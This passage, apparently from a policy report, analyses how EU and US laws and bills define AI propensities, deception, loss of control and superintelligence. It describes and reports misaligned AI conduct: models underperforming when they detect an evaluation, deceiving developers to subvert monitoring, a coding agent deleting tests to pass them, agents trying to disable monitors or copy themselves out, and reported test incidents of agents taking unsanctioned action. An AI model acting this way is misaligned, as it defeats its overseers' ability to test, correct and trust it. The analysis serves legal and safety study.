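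### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July without changing this classification. It revised the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions for smaller companies, but it did not change Articles 3(63) to 3(65), Article 51 or Annex XIII. The threshold was still $10^{25}$ FLOPs in the consolidated text of 27 July.

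The amendments did change who supervises products built on these models. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, the Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising the system, with some exceptions. The office can order the company to provide access to the system and can inspect the company's premises.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Enforcement began a year later, shortly after several disclosures relevant to models' tendencies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each described agents taking unsanctioned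 action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

Incidents like these raise doubts about the research exception in Article 3(63). A developer testing a model before release can argue that the Act does not yet treat it as a general-purpose AI model. However, recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and the Code of Practice calls for risk assessment during development as well as after release. The exception is in the Act's binding text, though, while the recital and the Code only help to interpret or apply that text.

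### Where goals return

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk without mentioning goals. Recital 110 comes close to mentioning them when it lists concerns that international bodies have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

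*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so its provisions on goals apply only after a model has been classified as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

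A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Schwab and colleagues note that only harmonised technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the EU has none for these models yet. They add that the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which could have extended the code to companies that had not signed it.

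Appendix 1.3 of the safety chapter sorts possible sources of systemic risk into 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 affordances and other contextual factors. The ten propensities are:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values;
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways;
- a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources;
- discriminatory bias;
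- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness;
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking";
- collusion with other AI systems;
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems.

Several subjects appear under more than one heading:

| Subject | As a capability | As a propensity | As an affordance or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive | None |
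| Human oversight | Ability to evade it | Harmful resistance to goal modification | Level of oversight in place |
| Tools | Ability to use them | None | Access to them |
| Other AI systems | None | Collusion, conflict or poor coordination | Interactions with them |

It makes sense to list deception as both an ability and a tendency because the two need different tests. A tester can measure the ability by telling a model to bluff in a card game and counting how often it fools people. To measure the tendency, the tester has to leave the model free to be honest, for example by letting it discover that it has deleted a user's file and then asking how the work went.

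The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight". Its example is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Such a model must be able to recognise a test, which the Code lists separately under "self-reasoning", and must tend to use that ability against the tester. Deliberate underperformance also suggests a learned goal, since the tester asked the model to do well.

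"Goal-pursuing" is harder to interpret because the Code puts the term in quotation marks without defining it. Taken literally, it describes every useful agent, including an assistant that keeps working until it has corrected a whole letter. The neighbouring phrases about resisting modification and seeking power suggest a narrower meaning, such as persisting with a goal after people have tried to change it or going beyond what they authorised. The Code's instruction to resolve doubts about its appendix on systemic risks by considering the probability and severity of harm also supports this reading.

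The two entries on misalignment can conflict. If an employer asks the email assistant to reject every applicant with a foreign-sounding name, a model that complies follows its user's intent but disregards fundamental rights, which the Code gives as an example of misalignment with human values. A model that refuses respects those rights but goes against its user's intent. An evaluator needs to know whose intent counts and which instructions take priority. The Code requires each signatory to give the AI Office a specification of how it intends the model to behave, including how the model should rank different instructions and which topics it should refuse. The AI Office can compare the model's behaviour with that document, but a model could follow the specification perfectly even if the specification is bad.

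Unreliable performance is an odd entry in a list of propensities. Capability means reliable success, so a model that gets the same calculation right one day and wrong the next may just be bad at arithmetic, with no other relevant tendency. Hallucination can reflect either a lack of capability or a propensity. A model may invent a court case because it lacks legal knowledge, or because it tends to guess when it could admit that it does not know.

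The labels matter in practice because the Code makes capabilities compulsory where propensities are optional. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set risk tiers, which help to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must define the tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities, so a company could write tiers for loss of control that mention only capabilities. The Code's security rules go further and exempt a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that the public can download. The company may then skip the safeguards in those rules, including those against the model copying itself out of the company's computers, even though that risk depends partly on the model's propensities.

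### Whether propensities count towards systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code also treats the link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, but it lists ten propensities as possible sources of that risk. If only capabilities can make a risk systemic, the role of the propensities is unclear.

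On a narrow reading, the listed propensities do not count in their own right. The legislature wrote "capabilities" and did not add "tendencies", though it could have. The Code is voluntary and provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so it cannot widen the category. Many of these propensities also occur in weak models. Chatbots hallucinated and showed discriminatory bias long before they became broadly capable, so those problems are hardly specific to the most advanced models.

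On a broad reading, a propensity counts if it combines with high-impact capabilities to create a risk that a weaker model would not pose. Article 3(2) of the Act supports this reading because it defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a model's propensities affect the probability. Recital 110 also supports it, since it mentions reliability, fairness and alignment with human intent when discussing systemic risk.

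Simple arithmetic favours the broad reading. Suppose a frontier model and a weaker model both make $a$ harmful attempts a day, and succeed with probabilities $s_F$ and $s_W$. The part of the risk that comes from the frontier model's greater capability is

$$\Delta R = a\,(s_F - s_W)$$

In the earlier example, the email assistant tried to open unauthorised files 20 times a day and succeeded half the time. If a weaker model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, greater capability would account for $20 \times (0.5 - 0.001) = 9.98$ successful intrusions a day. If both models tried five times as often, greater capability would account for 49.9 a day. The increase due to capability is specific to high-impact capabilities in the sense that it would nearly vanish without them, but its size also depends on the model's propensity to try to open unauthorised files.

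Under the same formula, the broad reading still excludes some risks. If a weak model and a strong one rank job applicants equally unfairly, $s_F - s_W$ is zero, and the unfairness is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer may still have to deal with it under other laws. The broad reading is the better interpretation because it still lets Article 3(65) limit which risks count, although only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

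The dispute matters less for loss of control at companies that have signed the Code, because the Code requires them to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It includes misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control. The choice of reading matters more for risks outside those four and for companies that comply by another route.

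### A model with equal scores and worse tendencies

The Code reduces some of a company's duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the company compares with a "safe reference model". The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full assessment or was released before the Code's safety chapter appeared. The company must know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the new model qualifies for a particular risk, the company does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk.

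Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, with allowances for negligible error and minor improvements. There must also be no known differences in characteristics such as capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

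Suppose a company's older agent tries to open unauthorised files in one task out of 50,000. The company trains a successor with stronger rewards for finishing tasks. The successor scores the same on tests of hacking, planning and AI research, so it meets the benchmark condition, but it tries to open unauthorised files in one task out of 10,000. If the company knows about this fivefold increase, the successor should fail the condition on known differences when the risk is loss of control, though it might still qualify when the risk is biological weapons.

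The company may not know that the two agents behave differently. If it watched each agent perform 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, it would have about a 2% chance of seeing an attempt by the older one and a 10% chance of seeing one by the successor. It would most likely see none from either and conclude that they behaved alike. A company that never looked would reach the same conclusion with less effort, so the word "known" gives companies a reason not to look.

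The Code offers some protection against this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error. The exemption also does not apply if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. A regulator could argue that stronger rewards for finishing tasks are such a ground, because they might well teach an agent to ignore obstacles. That argument would be easier to make if the Code required a test of propensities before a company could use the exemption for loss of control.

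The benchmark condition seems to be written for capabilities. A lower score is reassuring on a test of hacking skill, but it would normally be a bad sign on a test of honesty. The condition works for propensities only if the benchmark counts bad behaviour, so that a lower score means less of it.

### What it means to elicit a propensity

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out the full extent of what a model can do, such as by giving it better instructions or tools. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The glossary describes elicitation as systematically enhancing these so that evaluators can measure the full range the model can probably attain.

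This aim is sensible for capabilities, but enhancing a propensity may create the behavior the tester meant to measure. For example, an evaluator could train a model on thousands of lies until it lied constantly. That would show that someone can make the model dishonest, but would give little information about how often the original version lies.

The requirement makes more sense as a search for the conditions under which a tendency appears. Suppose the email assistant does 99% of its work under ordinary conditions, where it tries to open an unauthorised file in one task out of 100,000. The other 1% of tasks involve an urgent deadline and a locked file, and there it tries in one task out of 100. Its average rate is

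$$0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00011$$

or about 110 attempts per million tasks. Its worst rate is 10,000 per million. The average is useful for estimating the number of incidents, while the worst rate shows the developer what to fix and how an attacker might provoke the behaviour. An evaluator who reports a single figure for the model's "propensity" should say which of these it is.

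The Code supports measuring both a model's average behavior and its worst case, but does not distinguish between the two. Evaluators must at least match the setting in which people will use the model, including its tools, which helps them measure the average. They must also match the elicitation abilities of relevant criminals, who would look for the worst case or retrain a downloadable model to remove its refusals.

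Evaluators should also receive the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that developers have not trained to refuse requests. Testing that version is good for finding out what a model can do, but it may be misleading about what the released model tends to do, because training a model to refuse changes its tendencies. To measure propensities, evaluators need to test the version that people will use.

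Appendix 3.2 also directs evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test. This helps with measurements of both capabilities and propensities, since a model that detects an evaluation may hide its skills or behave better than usual.

### How much of the list benchmarks cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well public benchmarks match the Code's list. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, chose five of them, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

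A language model classified each question by the capabilities and propensities it could test. The researchers checked the classifier by comparing its answers with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. Their list had 13 capabilities and nine propensities. The final Code has one more of each, because it adds capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights and separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values.

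On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The researchers found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI development. They conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance with the EU's rules.

Most of the coverage that Prandi and colleagues found is in the two categories that are hardest to separate from competence, so the large share for hallucination does not mean that these benchmarks measure propensities well. A wrong answer to a history question may show that a model makes up facts, or only that it does not know the date of a battle. Tests of whether a model resists correction or seeks power must put it in a situation where it can choose whether to do so, which a multiple-choice question about chemistry does not do.

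The zeros also depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose. They left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety. Their six benchmarks consist of questions with set answers, so the study doesn't cover the tests that companies and government institutes run on agents. Those tests can reveal tendencies that a set of questions would miss, as the UK AI Security Institute's 19 incidents show. The final Code also calls for more than benchmarks, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But it requires evaluations of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves room for a company to test only some of these.

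### How far other countries have followed

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations for advanced AI around the world. A year later, few countries had written anything similar into law. Schwab and colleagues examined the situation as of 30 July 2026 in 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU. The study did not cover the United States or China.

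Seventeen of the 20 defined general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI. Fifteen of those relied on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea had also adopted a capability trigger and a power to designate individual models. South Korea adds a test based on how people use a system.

The gap in binding duties is wider. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require providers to assess systemic risks, although bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create similar duties. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. They acknowledge that they built their framework partly from EU law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete, but that would not explain why they found no evaluation duties elsewhere.

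Schwab and colleagues compare definitions of general-purpose AI on six features, none of which concerns a model's goals: scale, range of tasks, training on unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential impact. However, they could still include a law or policy without a suitable definition if it dealt with loss of control, because they regard that danger as inherent to advanced general-purpose AI.

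## Goals, loss of control and superintelligence in US law and bills

Lawmakers in the United States, like those in the EU, mostly decide which models to regulate based on a model's breadth and the computation used to train it. But American states have put more about a model's conduct into binding law than the EU has. California and New York both define harm to include a model deceiving its own developer. Several members of Congress have proposed definitions that refer directly to a system's goals, but none has become law.

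### California's definitions of harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models". These are models trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained using more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is above California's threshold.

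The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. A developer that used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations on initial training and $2 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold.

The model's conduct matters for two other definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things in that incident:

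- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In the first case a person usually makes the attempt, so the model's capability matters most. In the other two the model acts on its own, so its propensities matter as well. California does not require anyone to show what the model was aiming at, but the comparison with human crimes makes the question hard to avoid. Suppose an AI purchasing agent falsely tells a supplier that it has paid an invoice. A person who said this after misreading a bank statement would not be guilty of theft by false pretence, which requires an intent to defraud. If the agent makes the claim only when it will get goods by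 doing so, the comparison with fraud is much stronger. A court would have to infer an aim from that pattern, much as a tester infers a learned goal.

The other definition, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report to the state. Three of the four types involve harm: theft or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth type requires no harm and occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

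This fourth type concerns a propensity, and the words "to subvert" suggest a goal. Random gaps in the email assistant's activity log would probably come from a software fault, but if the only missing entries are those that record its attempts to open unauthorised files, concealment is a better explanation. The developer would have to report this only if the assistant also posed a catastrophic risk, and an email program that hides a few file requests probably would not.

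Deception does not count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a company that worked hard to provoke deception would have to report more incidents than one that never looked for it. Deception could still count if it happens in a test designed for another purpose, such as when a company tests a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly falsifies its results to get round the monitoring.

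### New York's two versions

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and replaced the text in 2026 with one much closer to California's law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds for computation and company revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. Their descriptions of critical safety incidents are also almost identical, and both include deception outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

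Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The New York legislature justifies the law by saying that advanced systems could have "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", that companies' voluntary disclosures are inconsistent, and that prompt reports would help the government notice dangerous capabilities as they emerge. The law requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but the law does not require a threshold for any propensity.

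The earlier text, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined AI by "human-defined objectives" and counted a model acting autonomously and "other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. This clause compares what the model did with its assigned goal. The incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages.

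Each version covers some incidents that the other does not. Suppose an agent told to repair one server breaks into a power company's control system and records every step truthfully in its log. The old text could count this as an incident because no user had asked for it. Under the new text, the break-in would not be deceptive, so it would count only if it led to one of the listed types of harm. If a user instead asks an agent to secretly disable the developer's monitoring, the new clause on deception could apply, but the old clause on behaviour would not, because the agent did what its user requested.

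The original version defined critical harm partly by conduct that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human committed it. The replacement names crimes such as murder and theft, which is clearer, but these also depend on a person's state of mind. The replacement also dropped a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law is now mainly about disclosure, so an assessment of a model's tendencies is more likely to appear in a company's report than to determine whether the company can release the model.

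### Loss of control without an injury

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk similarly. Its definition includes a model "evading control" by its developer or a user, with the same threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Its list of critical safety incidents is shorter and broader than those of the two states, and no incident on it requires an injury. The list covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, a failure of its risk-mitigation measures, and loss of control.

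| Event | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (law) | Great American AI Act draft (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Incident if it results in death or injury | Incident |
| Loss of control | Incident if it causes death or injury | Incident |
| Deceiving the developer to defeat monitoring | Incident if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk outside a test designed to elicit it | Not listed, but may count as loss of control or a failure of risk mitigation |
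| Failure of risk-mitigation measures | Not listed | Incident |

The draft is better suited to giving early warning, because an agent can escape its developer's control days before it hurts anyone, or without ever hurting anyone. But like the two states, the draft does not define loss of control. This matters less when the loss of control must lead to a death or injury to count, since that requirement excludes most trivial cases. Without it, a company would have to decide for itself whether an agent that ignored one instruction to stop but obeyed the second was out of control.

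The draft also defines "AI interpretability" as how well people can understand how a model processes information and forms plans, including how well they can identify the causes of deceptive or unintended behaviour. It would make the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation responsible for advancing US work on interpretability. Better interpretability could help companies and regulators distinguish a learned goal from a software fault that produces the same behaviour.

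### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) contains the most detailed definition of loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it remains a proposal. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

The bill lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". In shortened form, an AI system:

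1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
3. alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
4. operates beyond its intended scope;
5. pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended;
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

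Only the fifth mentions goals. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour aimed at deceiving human designers or operators. Its two examples are hiding a system's "true capabilities and objectives" and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown.

Yet the bill defines AI as technology that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", the wording of the 2020 federal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). This seems contradictory at first, because it is hard to see how a system that works towards objectives humans define could pursue goals they did not intend, or have objectives to hide from them.

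The two clauses use different senses of "goal". An assigned goal satisfies the bill's definition of AI, as it does the federal definition, even if the system also has other aims. The fifth item in the loss-of-control definition concerns a learned goal.

An objective can be both human-defined and unintended. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for every automatic test that its program passes, and the agent learns to delete the difficult tests whenever it can. The developer defined the objective of passing the tests but wanted a program that worked. By deleting tests, the agent meets both the bill's definition of AI and its definition of loss of control. The bill covers this behavior, called specification gaming, because the fifth item refers to goals that people *intended*, while the definition of AI refers to objectives that they *defined*.

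So the bill does not contradict itself, but the word "intended" raises another difficulty because designers and operators may want different things. If a company tells its email assistant to send fraudulent invoices, the bill, read literally, treats it as loss of control whether the assistant complies, which its designers did not intend, or refuses and warns the recipients, which the operator did not intend. A test protocol would need a rule for whose intentions come first, such as the ranking of instructions that the EU's code of practice asks companies to provide.

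The other items are broad too. Only the seventh mentions harm, so an assistant that writes 120 words when told to write 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions and, in the bill's terms, escaped control. S. 2938 uses the definition to specify what the Department of Energy should test for. The definition's breadth would be a serious flaw if the bill fined companies for each incident, but its fines of at least $1 million a day are for developers who refuse to take part in the programme or who deploy a system without taking part.

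A definition this broad could still make the results misleading. Testers might watch a model perform 10,000 tasks and see 300 small departures from instructions and two attempts to disable a monitor. A report that 3.02% of tasks involved loss of control would be accurate under the bill but would hide the two attempts, which matter far more than the small departures. Congress would learn more if the department reported each of the seven kinds of loss of control separately.

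The bill also counts an attempt at any of its listed incidents as an "adverse AI incident", so the department can record a model's failed attempt to disable its monitor. Such an attempt is evidence about the model's propensities, and a more capable successor with the same propensities might succeed. The bill also calls for data on the likelihood of incidents, which depends on how often a system makes such attempts. Its main instruction on method, however, is to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques that testers expect in the real world. Such tests would measure a model's worst-case behavior, so the department would also need to observe the model doing ordinary work to estimate its average rate of attempts.

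Hidden objectives are harder to find, since a system that hides them well will behave well whenever it detects a test. The bill helps somewhat by letting the department ask developers for a system's code, weights and training data. An evaluator could look in the training data for rewards that might have taught the unwanted goal, or check whether the model processes information differently when it detects signs of a test. Neither method is certain to work, but an evaluator who could only chat with the model could not try either.

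MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, praises the bill's focus on loss of control and scheming, which it argues are among the failures most likely to cause a civilisational catastrophe. It mainly criticises the bill for lacking a plan for international coordination and for not requiring disclosure before a company trains a system or uses it internally. The second criticism is largely right, because the bill forbids only deployment outside the company. But the bill's definition of a covered developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department might be able to request some information earlier than the commentary suggests.

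### What counts as superintelligence

S. 2938 also defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following characteristics. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments "in pursuit of broad objectives", it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

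The first characteristic mentions objectives but does not specify whose they are. An agent that runs a shipping company for a year because its owner told it to make a profit is pursuing a broad objective, and so is one that secretly decides to take over the company. The clause describes competence at long, loosely specified work, so a perfectly obedient system could satisfy it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has a looser definition that a system can meet in either of two ways. A system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither condition refers to the system's goals.

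The difference between "and" and "or" is easiest to see with sets. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the systems that have each of the three characteristics in S. 2938. Let $P$ be the systems that meet the Sanders–Casar performance test, and $D$ those that could disempower humanity. The two definitions cover

$$A \cap B \cap C \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \cup D$$

The number of systems S. 2938 covers cannot exceed the number with the least common of its three characteristics. If 12 systems have characteristic $A$, eight have $B$ and five have $C$, it would cover at most five. The Sanders–Casar definition covers at least as many systems as the larger of $P$ and $D$. If eight systems are in $P$ and three are in $D$, it would cover between eight and 11.

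Four imaginary systems show what the extra coverage consists of.

| System | S. 2938: all three | Sanders–Casar summary: either one |
|---|---|---|
| Answers single questions better than experts in most fields, but does nothing between questions | No | Yes |
| Runs a company for a year and matches people in most fields, but cannot change itself | No | Yes |
| Could seize control of governments and armed forces, but is worse than people at most other tasks | No | Yes |
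| Has all three characteristics in S. 2938 | Yes | Yes |

The third system is the best argument for joining the criteria with "or". A machine able to overthrow governments would be dangerous even if it performed poorly at unrelated tasks, but S. 2938 would exclude it because it lacks breadth. The best argument for "and" is the first system, which only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers.

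These classifications are less stable than the table suggests, because both definitions also cover systems that someone could easily modify to qualify. A programmer might turn the question-answerer into a long-running agent by adding a simple loop that feeds its answers back to it and connects it to other software. If the agent could also rewrite its own code, it might meet the definition in S. 2938. The third characteristic in S. 2938 is also loose, since it requires only that a system could "potentially" have a capacity that might "plausibly" defeat control.

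Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would assess whether systems were approaching superintelligence and give Congress options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. Sanders and Casar, whose definition is broader, propose harsher consequences. They would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for people who broke the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

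### The ban as introduced

Sanders and Casar introduced the full bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that its first alternative is a system that beats human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks. This appears narrower than the summary, because a system that equals human experts in 40 of 100 fields might cover "a broad range" but would not beat them in most. The second alternative now includes planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

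The bill's list of six "precursor" traits matters more than either alternative. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction.

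These are again capabilities. A model that can bluff convincingly in a card game has some capacity to deceive humans, even if it never lies outside the game. Read literally, the bill would ban that model as well as one that lies habitually. Sanders and Casar also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It may be difficult to do this without removing useful skills, because an agent that can manage servers can also stop a program, including one meant to switch it off. Developers might find it easier to restrict the agent's permissions or train it to accept shutdown, but neither removes the capability.

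The sponsors' reasons are more about control and independence. Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites several cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control, including OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It also accuses AI companies of failing to act on earlier promises to pause if their safeguards fell behind.

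A capability test can be a reasonable response to those worries. If nobody can reliably tell whether a very capable system has an unwanted goal, a ban that depended on proving one would come too late. A well-behaved system might also become dangerous if someone stole and retrained it. However, the ban would apply equally to a safe system, if developers ever learned how to build one and prove it was safe.

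ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, criticizes the bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sees arguments for a temporary pause and supports a new agency, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

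*Reason* objects more precisely that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list of precursors. *Reason* adds that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a system that automates research qualifies without meeting that test. The objection is convincing as a reading of the text, although supporters of a pause might not consider it a mistake to outlaw these systems.

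The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly designing better AI systems). *Reason* points out that the current bill mentions the term once and does not define it, so the narrower bill would need to define it.

The federal government also uses "superintelligence" in a sense unrelated to either bill. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 30 September 2026) applies the phrase to the agency's general work on AI research, testing and standards. In that sense, the word could cover even a spam filter, so a statute that used it without a definition would be very hard to apply.

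### Artificial general intelligence in defence law

Congress has passed a law that uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) without defining it, although the earlier bill behind the law did define it. Senator Mike Rounds introduced that bill, *S. 2604* (2025), in July 2025. It would have created a steering committee on AGI in the Department of Defense. It defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. It did not mention goals.

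That is close to the first alternative in the Sanders–Casar summary, and even closer to the second characteristic of superintelligence in S. 2938, which also refers to "most" tasks. A system that Rounds would have called AGI and asked the Pentagon to plan for could therefore count as superintelligence under the summary and be illegal to build. Roll Call describes the more common usage, in which superintelligence means AI that surpasses AGI.

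Congress included a version of the committee in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines "innovation ecosystem" and takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from section 238(g), the older defence definition. It does not define AGI, although the committee must prepare a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, forecast which technologies could lead to it and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it.

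The lack of a definition matters less here than it would in a ban, because the committee writes plans and a report, and no one faces criminal penalties if its members disagree about the term. Leaving the term undefined may help them consider several kinds of advanced system. But they cannot usefully forecast when an adversary will achieve AGI without agreeing on what counts as AGI. One member might mean a model that passes most professional exams, while another might mean an agent that could command a fleet for a month.

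Under section 1535, the committee is also to consider how commanders can keep oversight of AI systems and override them. This addresses loss of control without requiring anyone to decide what goals a system pursues. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on AI provisions in defence law, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. They found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the committee, though the law does not require an announcement.

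### Systems that set their own goals

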